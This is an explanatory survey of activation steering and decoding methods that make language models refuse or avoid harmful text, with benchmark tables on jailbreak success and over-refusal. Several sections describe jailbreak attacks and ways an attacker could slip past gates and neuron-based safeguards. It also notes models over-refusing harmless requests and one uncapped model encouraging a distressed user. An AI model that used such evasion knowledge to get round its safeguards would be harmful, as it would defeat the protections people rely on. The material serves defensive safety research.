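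Wang and colleagues got a slightly better result on ToxiGen, 0.173 against 0.183, by building a new vector for each input from the 256 most similar training examples, but searching for those examples delays every request. Choosing heads well matters less if the software steers only one. When Nguyen and colleagues steered single heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, either the rest of the model seemed to compensate or the output broke down into repeated tokens.

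### A vector for each kind of harm

Steering with the refusal direction is too indiscriminate for some products. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a character in a crime-themed game, who needs to be able to talk about crime and would spoil the game by refusing. Their method, SafeSteer, computes a separate vector for each category of harm, pointing from unsafe text towards safe text, which need not be a refusal. For example, when asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model suggested killing the opponent, while the steered model recommended fighting fair and controlling one's emotions.

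Ghosh and colleagues tested it on three of the eleven categories in CatQA, a set of harmful questions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The safe side of the subtraction came from either harmless questions that GPT-4 wrote to match each category or general instructions from Alpaca, a public data set. The table gives the share of unsafe answers at the best-performing layer in each case.

| Model | Category | Unsteered | Matched harmless questions | General instructions |
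|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Adult content | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Llama-2-7B | Hate, harassment, violence | 80% | 65% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Physical harm | 80% | 55% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Adult content | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hate, harassment, violence | 92.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Physical harm | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, so each test may have used only about 40 questions, and choosing the best layer after the tests makes any method look better. With the matched questions, Llama-3-8B's coherence score also fell by a third or more. On a larger test with BeaverTails, a data set of prompts and answers in 14 categories of harm, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were unsafe fell from 61–85% to 0.7–3.3%. Llama-2-7B's share fell only to 32–58%.

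The general instructions did at least as well as the matched questions, which is surprising because matching should remove the topic from the vector and leave only the harm. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that when two texts are on the same topic, the model's activations may differ too little to give a useful signal. A vector that points from questions about violence to questions about everything else may also simply move the model off the subject, and an answer about something else counts as safe. Ghosh and colleagues do report that answers stayed on topic better when they limited the safe examples to ones containing some form of refusal.

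*SafeSteer* (Ghosh et al., 2025), a preprint, compares its method with an older one, contrastive activation addition, on Llama-2-7B-chat, a model with extensive safety training. In the hate-speech category, helpfulness was 3.29 without steering, 3.46 with SafeSteer and 1.96 with the older method, on a scale of about 0 to 4. The comparison measured the quality of the answers, not their safety. Both methods used a multiplier of 0.5, but their vectors differed, so they may not have steered the model equally strongly. Ghosh and colleagues say SafeSteer is not good enough to be a product's only safeguard. When SafeSteer failed, the model sometimes drifted into fictional stories.

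### Features and single neurons

All these methods need examples of the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum in which most of the terms are zero:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Ideally, each feature matches one recognisable concept, and a developer steers the model by adding the direction for the concept they want. In an early report, Anthropic found that artificially activating a feature changed a model's behaviour predictably.

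On AxBench, a later benchmark for steering methods, sparse autoencoders performed poorly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes much of this poor performance to the choice of feature. Amplifying a feature that activates when the model reads about weapons does not necessarily make the model write about weapons. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved the AxBench results two- to threefold, bringing them much closer to those of methods trained on labelled examples.

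A model's own neurons may provide a ready-made dictionary of steering vectors. A neuron in a multi-layer perceptron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out that a neuron is therefore already a steering vector, with a strength that depends on the context. They used either an AI agent or a similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. The neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did, with no training or labelled examples, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

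Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many activate for unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap look at what neurons add rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

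A neuron can have a clear meaning and still be a poor way to control a model. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an unsigned website, reports the results of pushing each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down and asking the model who it was. In 3.9% of the replies, the model named someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. The site's makers started with a push 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream and weakened it whenever the reply was incoherent. They needed more than two attempts per push on average, so the strongest setting evidently often produced incoherent replies. They asked only one question, and another AI model did the labelling.

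### Are concepts really directions?

Most of these methods assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tests two claims that Chris Olah of Anthropic made when he set out the hypothesis: that adding two directions combines their concepts, and that a larger magnitude along a direction means more of its concept, or more confidence that the concept is present.

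Hewitt trained a single vector $v$ together with four strengths $\alpha_i$ for four tasks, one of which was to write with negative sentiment. At each strength, adding $\alpha_i v$ steered the model towards a different task and not the other three. Changing a vector's strength can therefore change which behaviour the model shows, not only how much of it. In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. Adding them together steered it towards an unrelated third task.

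Steering more strongly in the same direction can set off a different computation, because later layers do not respond in proportion to what they receive. One neuron may stay inactive until its input passes a threshold, and another may start to counteract the first at a higher threshold.

Hewitt's vectors can be criticised as artificial, because gradient descent adjusted their numbers until the strange behaviour appeared, whereas a difference in means comes from activations that the model produces by itself. Hewitt replies that an average of points in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors trained by gradient descent generally steer better than averages. Hewitt also invites anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it. Trained vectors can also capture real behaviour. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*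 describes vectors, each trained on one example, that affected refusal and other behaviour across many inputs.

That reply is partly fair, but the experiments don't show how often ordinary directions have the effects that a direction can have. For refusal, there is some evidence that steering works consistently. *What Drives Representation Steering?* found that vectors from different steering methods, applied at the same layer, worked through interchangeable parts of the model. That would be surprising if a vector's effect depended largely on how it was found.

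Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works well, that simple classifiers can extract a lot of information from activations, and that some directions may be linear. Steering is therefore still a usable technique, but developers can't assume that its effects extrapolate. A vector that makes a model more careful at strength 2 may not make it even more careful at strength 4, and a vector against hate speech and one against violence may have a different effect when added together. They would have to test every strength and combination that the product will use.

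### How post-training changes the effect

Steering seems to rely on what a model learns in post-training, when companies take a model trained to predict text and train it further to behave as an assistant. In Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, steering a set of neurons tied to refusal had little effect on the behaviour of base models, which have had no post-training. Nous Research concludes that base models already contain the structure and that later training connects it to refusal. This matches the self-reminder results, in which the model with the least safety training benefited least. However, SafeSteer did reduce unsafe answers in Llama models with little or no safety training, perhaps because it steered towards safe text rather than refusal.

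Nguyen and colleagues post-trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three separate ways: on example answers, on example answers with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of better and worse answers. In all three models, post-training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the examples with reasoning produced a noticeably different direction from the other two methods. A developer who retrains a model should therefore recompute the vector. An old vector may still be somewhat useful in a closely related model, since Ghosh and colleagues report better results for Llama-2-7B with vectors from its chat version.

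The choice of model mattered as much as the training. The Llama model trained on example answers got 35.5% of a set of general-knowledge questions right without steering, 16.5% at steering strength 5 and none at strength 10. Random guessing would get some right because the questions are multiple-choice, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. The other two Llama versions did little better. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed at any strength tested. Nguyen and colleagues think Llama stores safety behaviour and factual knowledge in overlapping parts of its activations, while Gemma keeps them more separate.

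Steering can also reduce excessive refusals caused by post-training. The Gemma version trained on pairs of answers was very hard to jailbreak, but it refused 31.2% of a set of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. Steering it away from refusal at strength 20 lowered that to 20.4% and raised attack success only marginally. The models all have 8 or 9 billion parameters. Small differences in these results may not mean much, because 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two supposedly identical runs of one Gemma version.

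## How can steering be made to act only when it is needed?

A steering vector added at every token changes harmless answers as well as harmful ones. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, steered Qwen3-8B along the refusal direction with no condition attached, and attack success fell from 87.3% to zero. But the model also refused 96.5% of the prompts that it had originally answered safely, up from 24.9%. (The starting figure is above zero because a refusal counts as a safe answer too.)

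Lowering the steering strength only partly solves the problem of lost ability. For 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) searched for a useful strength that kept losses on three standard tests within a set limit. With a limit of 1%, the search ended at zero strength, or no steering, in 32 of the 56 cases. With a limit of 3%, this happened in only one. The rule used a cautious lower estimate of each score, so steering might have done little real damage in some of the 32 cases. Still, a company that will accept almost no loss of ability often can't steer every request.

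The alternative is a gate, a test on the model's activations that determines whether, or how strongly, the intervention acts.

### Testing the prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, paired the steering vector $v$ with a condition vector $c$, which represents a kind of request. Their method, CAST, adds $v$ only if the activation passes a threshold:

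$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(h, \operatorname{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The term $\operatorname{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If $c$ is (0, 1), the activation (3, 1) has a similarity of about 0.32 and (1, 3) has one of about 0.95, so steering above a threshold of 0.5 affects only (1, 3). In real models, steering sometimes has to act below the threshold instead. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, it came on when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

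To find the condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues paired each of 4,050 machine-generated harmful requests with an ordinary instruction from Alpaca. They took the direction along which the activations varied most, then tried many layers and thresholds and kept the combination that best separated the two groups. On new prompts, conditional steering raised a Qwen 1.5 chat model's refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful requests and from 0% to 2.2% for harmless ones. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones.

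A developer can also combine conditions into rules, such as refusing anything that is either hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, which would suit a health assistant. The reversed rule also worked on subjects that Lee and colleagues had not used to build the vectors, such as gambling.

The low refusal rates on harmless prompts were measured on an easy test. Those prompts also came from Alpaca, where a typical task is to name two countries that use the euro. A gate can separate such tasks from requests for a bomb recipe and still confuse a question about killing a computer process with one about killing a person.

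*CLEAR* (2026) replaces the on-off switch with a dial, and the steering vector with an adapter. In the layers that the adapter modifies, the model normally multiplies the activation by a frozen matrix $W$. The adapter supplies a small trained correction $\Delta W$, and a gate value $g$ between 0 and 1 scales it:

$$h' = (W + g\,\Delta W)\,h$$

The software first runs the prompt through the model with the adapter off. A small network computes $g$ from the activations of three layers, and the software uses that value to generate the whole answer. Training used about 260,000 prompts, including harmless ones written to look like jailbreaks, but the adapter was trained only on the harmful ones. The table compares this method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with retraining all the weights and with leaving the adapter on for every request. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests, and XSTest includes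 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Test | Original model | All weights retrained | Adapter always on | Gated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on HarmBench | 32.25% | 2.00% | 0.00% | 0.50% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| School maths problems solved | 75.06% | 66.34% | 66.72% | 73.46% |
| General-knowledge questions right | 66.76% | 63.86% | 64.18% | 63.62% |

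The gate restored most of the maths score but none of the general-knowledge score, so it probably stayed partly open on the knowledge questions. In four Qwen models, the average gate value was only 0.07 to 0.24 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, so the adapter's strength differed little between them. The HarmBench test seems to have used requests without jailbreaks, so the fall to 0.50% is better evidence about plain harmful requests than about disguised ones.

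### A push that depends on the activation

*AlphaSteer* (2025) does without a separate switch. It multiplies the activation by a trained matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \Delta h, \qquad \Delta h_{\text{benign}} \approx 0, \qquad \Delta h_{\text{malicious}} \approx r$$

Here $r$ is the refusal direction. Training restricts $\Delta$ to the null space of the benign activations, so multiplying any of them by $\Delta$ gives roughly zero. Within that restriction, training fits $\Delta$ to turn malicious activations into $r$.

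Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose all benign activations have a second entry of zero, like (2, 0), and take

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the benign activation (2, 0) by this matrix gives (0, 0), so the activation doesn't move. Multiplying the jailbreak activation (3, 1) gives (0, 2), which moves it to (3, 3). Adding the refusal direction at strength 2 to every activation would move the jailbreak to the same point, but it would also move the benign activation.

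Real benign activations don't have an entry that is always zero, so the method has to rely on directions in which they hardly vary. The matrix is also large, with nearly 17 million entries at each steered layer for activations of 4,096 numbers. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) argues that the matrix's size makes it prone to overfitting a small training set.

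### Testing every token

A gate set from the prompt cannot respond to an answer that turns harmful halfway through. CLEAR does not recalculate its gate value after the answer begins. CAST could in principle check each new token, but according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), its standard implementation checks only during prefill, to save computation.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues instead calculate a gate value for each token at each steered layer. Their method, DSAS, blends the original activation with the steered one, and for an ordinary steering vector the blend simplifies to

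$$h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,(h + \alpha v) = h + g(h)\,\alpha v$$

The gate $g(h)$ is a probe, a small classifier that gives the probability that an activation comes from unwanted text. It was trained on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Individual words had no toxicity labels, so the probe was trained on the average activation of each sentence, although it has to classify single tokens when it is used.

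DSAS was tested on toxic language against other steering methods, each at the setting that gave the least toxicity while keeping losses in fluency and knowledge within fixed limits. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the toxicity score was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with contrastive activation addition always on, and 9.8% when the DSAS gate controlled when the same vectors were applied. CAST scored 11.1% and AlphaSteer 16.3%. On Gemma 2 2B, always-on steering scored 4.5%, better than CAST at 14.1% and AlphaSteer at 6.9%, and adding the DSAS gate lowered this to 3.5%. The comparison may be unfair to CAST and AlphaSteer, which their developers designed to produce refusals rather than milder language.

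In a harmless demonstration by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, the gate kept steering from disrupting an unrelated story. They steered a model away from bananas and asked it to continue a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. The model produced text about computer code when steering was always on, but with the gate it continued with an old man who had many children.

Even when a token needs steering, most of the vector's entries may not. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a gate for each entry of the activation:

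$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $g(h)$ is the gate from CAST or DSAS. Each $m$ is a list of ones and zeros. An entry of $m^{\text{sep}}$, which the software computes in advance, is 1 if the values at that position reliably differ between wanted and unwanted text. An entry of $m^{\text{post}}$ is 1 if the current value at that position is more likely for unwanted text than for wanted text, assuming the values for each kind of text follow a bell curve.

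In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average was (2, 4) for refused requests and (2, 0) for answered ones. The first entry has the same average in both groups, so if its spread is also the same, $m^{\text{sep}}$ switches it off. If the second entry has the same spread in both groups, the dividing line is at 2, halfway between 0 and 4. The activation (3, 1) gets a push because its second entry is below 2, while (3, 3) gets none.

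With a similar limit on lost ability, DSAS alone cut Gemma-3 4B's share of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the entry-level gates cut it to 0.48%. Adding the gates to CAST lowered the share from 3.70% to 2.14%. Most of the improvement came from $m^{\text{post}}$. The gain was smaller when the task was to avoid subjects such as babies or football. With the gates, Qwen-3 1.7B still mentioned the subject 61% as often as it did without steering, compared with 67% for CAST alone.

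### Choosing the edit by concept

All these gates scale a vector or matrix that the developer has fixed in advance. Garg and colleagues' method, TRACE, also picks the direction of the push to match what the model is writing. It learns a codebook of 800 recurring activation patterns, which they call concepts, and assigns each new token to the nearest one. A concept counts as harmful if it turns up more often than average in harmful answers, with a correction for rare concepts:

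$$p_c = \frac{H_c + 10r}{N_c + 10}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training answers containing concept $c$, $H_c$ is how many of those were harmful, and $r$ is the overall share of harmful answers. If $r$ is 20% and a concept appears in ten answers, eight of them harmful, then $p_c$ is (8 + 2)/20, or 50%. Ten answers aren't much evidence, so the estimate is well below the raw 80%.

For each harmful concept, TRACE finds the benign concept with the closest average activation. When a token falls under the harmful concept, TRACE rotates the token's activation in the direction from the harmful average to the benign one, without changing its length. It rotates activations further for concepts that are more harmful, and does not rotate the activations of tokens under benign concepts.

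Garg and colleagues compared the method with others on prompts from WildGuard, a public safety data set. The first figure in each pair is attack success on prompts that originally drew a harmful answer, and the second is the refusal rate on prompts that originally drew a safe one.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87.3% / 24.8% | 85.4% / 30.7% | 84.1% / 23.3% |
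| Refusal direction, always on | 0% / 96.5% | 0% / 92.7% | 0% / 99.9% |
| Self-reminder | 28.9% / 32.6% | 59.2% / 35.6% | 56.1% / 24.0% |
| CAST | 27.8% / 49.0% | 70.9% / 42.7% | 29.7% / 46.6% |
| TRACE | 30.6% / 25.4% | 59.2% / 31.3% | 43.5% / 23.4% |

TRACE hardly changed the refusal rate, but on Qwen and Llama it stopped no more attacks than the self-reminder. It did much better on a second data set, S-Eval, where it cut attack success on Qwen from 63.4% to 6.2%, while the self-reminder cut it to 18.2%. Not all of CAST's extra refusals are mistakes, because some of the prompts with safe answers were presumably harmful requests that the model had deflected, and a gate that reads the prompt should react to those.

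TRACE also records which concept triggered each edit and which benign concept the edit steered toward, so a developer can investigate why a harmless answer changed. Garg and colleagues had another model name the concepts for Qwen. Of the 796 concepts common enough to examine, 422 received consistent names.

### Particular steps and a last resort

Developers sometimes know in advance when to intervene. An AI agent can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and a developer may want to influence only the decision to call one. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, instructed models to begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". When a model was about to write a heading, the software reran that single step with a vector that pushed the model away from the tool. They wanted to prevent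 wasteful calls rather than harmful ones, but the same approach could apply to an agent about to send an email or delete a file.

On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average number of code calls fell from 1.93 to 0.35, while its accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. On questions that needed up-to-date information, searches fell from 2.05 to 1.50 and accuracy from 56.0% to 45.0%. Fewer searches can't fully explain this drop in accuracy, because a different intervention that made the model search more also lowered its accuracy, to 44.0%. Detecting a heading is easy and reliable, but it doesn't show whether the tool is needed.

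Steering can also fail even when it comes on at the right moment, so *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) includes a fixed refusal as a fallback. The method identifies neurons that activate mainly on aggressive text in all seven languages studied. At every token, it averages the activity of these neurons, counting negative values as zero. If the average exceeds a threshold, it weakens the neurons, adds a steering vector that points towards non-aggressive text, and recomputes the next token. If the average stays too high for a set number of tokens in a row, it abandons the answer and returns the prewritten refusal.

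Basu and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1% of harmless texts would exceed it, but the software repeats the test at every token. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 300-token answer would have a 95% chance of at least one. The real figure should be lower because neighbouring tokens are not independent, and a single false alarm triggers only a mild edit. Basu and colleagues call the prewritten refusal a safety floor that no attack on the neurons can bypass. An attack can't change the refusal's wording, but one that keeps the neurons' activity low would prevent the refusal from appearing.

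### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

Role-play jailbreaks, like most of those in the self-reminder experiments, draw a model away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention that acts when a model moves away from that character.

They began with 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and five system prompts for each. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model checked which answers were in character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over those answers to get a vector for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is a difference in means:

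$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

A subtraction like this always produces some direction, so they also looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without labeling which one was the assistant. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the ordinary assistant close to one end. The roles had similar positions along it in all three models, and it pointed roughly the same way as the axis.

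Steering along the axis changed the character the model played. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made jailbreaks less effective, and the model often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

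Models also drifted along the axis without any attack. Lu and colleagues had three other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing kept the models close to the assistant end, while conversations that resembled therapy or pressed the model about its own nature moved them steadily away. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well, but not how far it had moved since the previous turn, so drift seems to depend more on what the user keeps asking than on any tendency to continue by itself. Drift can also be reversed. After a jailbreak made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back toward the assistant end, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half the runs.

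Harmful answers were very rare close to the assistant end, but distance from it is not harmful in itself. An angel and a demon are about equally far from that end, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

Activation capping sets a floor $\tau$ under the activation's component along the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The term $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the dot product, which measures how far the activation extends in the direction of $v$. If the activation is (3, 1), the direction is (0, 1) and the floor is 2, the dot product is 1. This is 1 below the floor, so the minimum is −1 and the activation becomes (3, 2). For the activation (3, 3), the dot product is 3, which is above the floor, so the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Adding the vector at strength 2 would have moved both activations by 2, including the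 one already in the normal range.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models studied, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for similar questions without a jailbreak. A model rated the answers, and its ratings matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of the model. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and that some settings raised scores slightly. Anthropic, where several of them work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary.

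By either figure, between a quarter and a half of the attacks would still succeed. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings using the same tests on which they report the results, which tends to make a method look better than it is. The floor of the "normal range" is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so many of those answers must fall a little below it and get a small push. The test scores suggest that these pushes do little damage.

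Lu and colleagues also replayed several long conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind, and the uncapped model encouraged the idea. The capped model recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays reused the user's original messages, but a real person would have replied differently to the gentler answers. Neither model is among the most advanced, and both answered without step-by-step reasoning.

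### What a gate lets through

An intervention can be no better than the test that triggers it. If a gate catches a share $r$ of attacks, then

$$\text{attack success} = (1 - r)\,a_{\text{missed}} + r\,a_{\text{caught}}$$

where $a_{\text{missed}}$ and $a_{\text{caught}}$ are the success rates of the attacks that the gate misses and catches. Suppose it catches 90%, steering defeats every one of those, and 80% of the missed attacks succeed. Overall attack success is then 8%, and a stronger or better-aimed vector cannot lower it. In the AlphaSteer example, a jailbreak with the activation (3, 0) would get no push at any strength. False alarms set the corresponding limit on harmless requests, and there can be many of them on real traffic.

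The attacks that a gate misses may also be the ones that matter most. A gate reads the same activations that determine whether the model refuses, so a harmful request disguised well enough to avoid refusal might also get past the gate. But if models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, as research cited by Nguyen and colleagues suggests, a gate trained to detect harmfulness could still catch a jailbreak that the model fails to refuse.

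*CLEAR* tests an attack that alters the model's activations directly. With an extra defence that pulls suspicious activations back towards benign ones, the attack succeeded against the gated model 0% to 18.4% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 31% to 54% for the always-on adapter. But the attack was designed only to make a harmful opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely. An attacker who knew about the gate would also try to lower the gate value.

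Gates also differ in how they fail. When a threshold gate like CAST's misses an attack, steering stays off and the model's original training is the only protection. When a DSAS probe cannot tell harmful text from harmless, it gives values near 0.5, so the vector acts at about half strength on everything. This keeps some protection but again degrades harmless answers.

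## How can the next-word probabilities be changed to keep harmful text out?

Steering changes the logits indirectly, through the layers above the one it acts on. The methods in this section change the logits themselves, or the probabilities computed from them, so they need a way to identify which tokens lead to harm.

### Lists of words

A banned-word list sets the logit of each listed token to minus infinity, so softmax gives that token a probability of zero. In the lock-picking example, banning "Sure" leaves "Sorry" with a probability of 0.73 and "The" with 0.27. A real vocabulary also contains "Certainly", "Here" and "First", and any of these can start the same answer as "Sure".

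A list of banned words can catch slurs, which are offensive in themselves. But most harm lies in the meaning of a passage, and the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Instructions for making a poison consist largely of words like "heat", "stir" and "filter". *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the dangerous word is "her", which is too common to ban. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the word "her" leads towards violence, while "his" might lead to a coat.

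An and colleagues replace the ban with a small change to the probabilities, based on word statistics. They count how often each token occurs in text with the desired quality and in text without it, then score the token by the logarithm of the ratio between its odds in the two kinds of text. A word four times as common in polite text as elsewhere scores about 1.4. They divide each score by its standard error so that a word seen only twice can't get an extreme value. At each step, the software takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5.

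The scores matter, since shuffling them among the tokens cut accuracy at hitting a requested reading level by 28 to 46 percentage points. The evidence on toxicity is weaker. In tests on base Llama models, GPT-4o judged whether the text had the requested quality, and accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 76.9% for DExperts and 50.3% for a plain prompt. But some of the requests were for toxic text, which the plain prompt almost never produced, and this lowered its accuracy. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can steer text in either direction than that it suppresses toxicity. An and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and they warn that a table built for a harmful goal would work just as well. The method is attractive because looking up a score takes almost no time and no second model has to run.

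### An expert and an anti-expert

A table gives "her" the same score in every sentence. A language model can score it in context, and DExperts uses two of them. The expert is a model trained on acceptable text and the anti-expert is one trained on the unwanted kind. Both read the text so far and compute logits for the next token, $z^+$ and $z^-$. The software adds the difference to the base model's logits $z$:

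$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

Suppose the base model gives "Sure", "Sorry" and "The" the logits (2, 1, 0), the expert gives them (0, 2, 0), and the anti-expert gives them (2, 0, 0). Subtracting the anti-expert's logits from the expert's gives (−2, 2, 0). Adding this difference to the base model's logits at a strength $\alpha$ of 1 gives (0, 3, 0). The exponentials of these new logits are 1, 20.09 and 1, so the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.24 to 0.91 and that of "Sure" falls from 0.67 to 0.05.

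Since softmax exponentiates the logits, adding a difference of logits amounts to multiplying by a ratio of probabilities:

$$P'(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Where the two helper models assign the same probabilities, the ratio is 1 and the base model's probabilities don't change. The quality of harmless text should therefore drop less than it did when Hu and colleagues subtracted an unsafe model's logits directly from the main model's.

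The helpers can be much weaker than the base model, so they might promote a token that makes no sense. To prevent this, DExperts first narrows the choice to the base model's likely tokens, and the helpers can only reorder those.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large, with helpers trained on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic public comments. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The chance that an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 as toxic fell from 52% to 12–13%. It was still 46% when the non-toxic expert wrote the text by itself, so the contrast between the two helpers evidently provides more information than the expert alone. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32 with the largest helpers and to 38 with the smallest, so the text became somewhat less natural.

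Human raters saw a smaller effect. They picked DExperts as the less toxic of two continuations only 10% more often than they picked plain GPT-2. Part of the gap arises because raters compared single continuations, while the classifier's figure counted a set of 25 as toxic if even one of them was.

An anti-expert matched the best earlier method after training on only about 650 toxic comments, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The approach also worked on a GPT-3 model, cutting the toxicity figure from 51.5% to 11.1%, even though OpenAI's interface showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The main drawback is that running the helpers makes generation roughly two to three times slower.

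### Changing only the first two tokens

DExperts dealt with rude language that models produce from harmless prompts. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to defending against jailbreaks. They noticed that a successful jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely opening but leaves words like "Sorry" among the top candidates, so a defence only has to move a refusal up a few places in the ranking.

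Their expert is the original model with a small adapter. They collected 36 harmful requests, had the model answer them, used GPT-4 to keep only the refusals and trained the adapter on those. At each step, the software lists the tokens that rank highly in both models, extending the lists until they share at least five. It then computes

$$P'(v) = P(v) + \alpha\,\big(P_{\text{expert}}(v) - P(v)\big)$$

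At $\alpha = 1$ this gives the expert's own probabilities, and at the value of 3 used in the main tests it overshoots them. If the original probabilities for "Sure", "Sorry" and "The" are (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and the expert's are (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), the results are (−0.74, 1.62, 0.12). These are no longer probabilities, but greedy decoding still works because it just picks the word with the largest value, here "Sorry".

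SafeDecoding changes the next-word probabilities for only the first two tokens, then lets the original model continue alone. A jailbreak that gets the model to open with "Sure" usually gets the rest of the answer too, and forcing the model to open with "I cannot" uses the same effect for defence. Changing the probabilities at every step would also slow the model down and make its answers overcautious.

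The table shows attack success on Vicuna 7B. AutoDAN generates jailbreak prompts by mutating and recombining earlier ones, and DeepInception places the request inside a fictional scenario.

| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 42% | 4% |
| PAIR | 88% | 48% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 0% |

On Llama 2 7B, where the attacks worked much less often to begin with, none succeeded more than 4% of the time. The score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of following instructions, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2. Each token took 7% longer to generate on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

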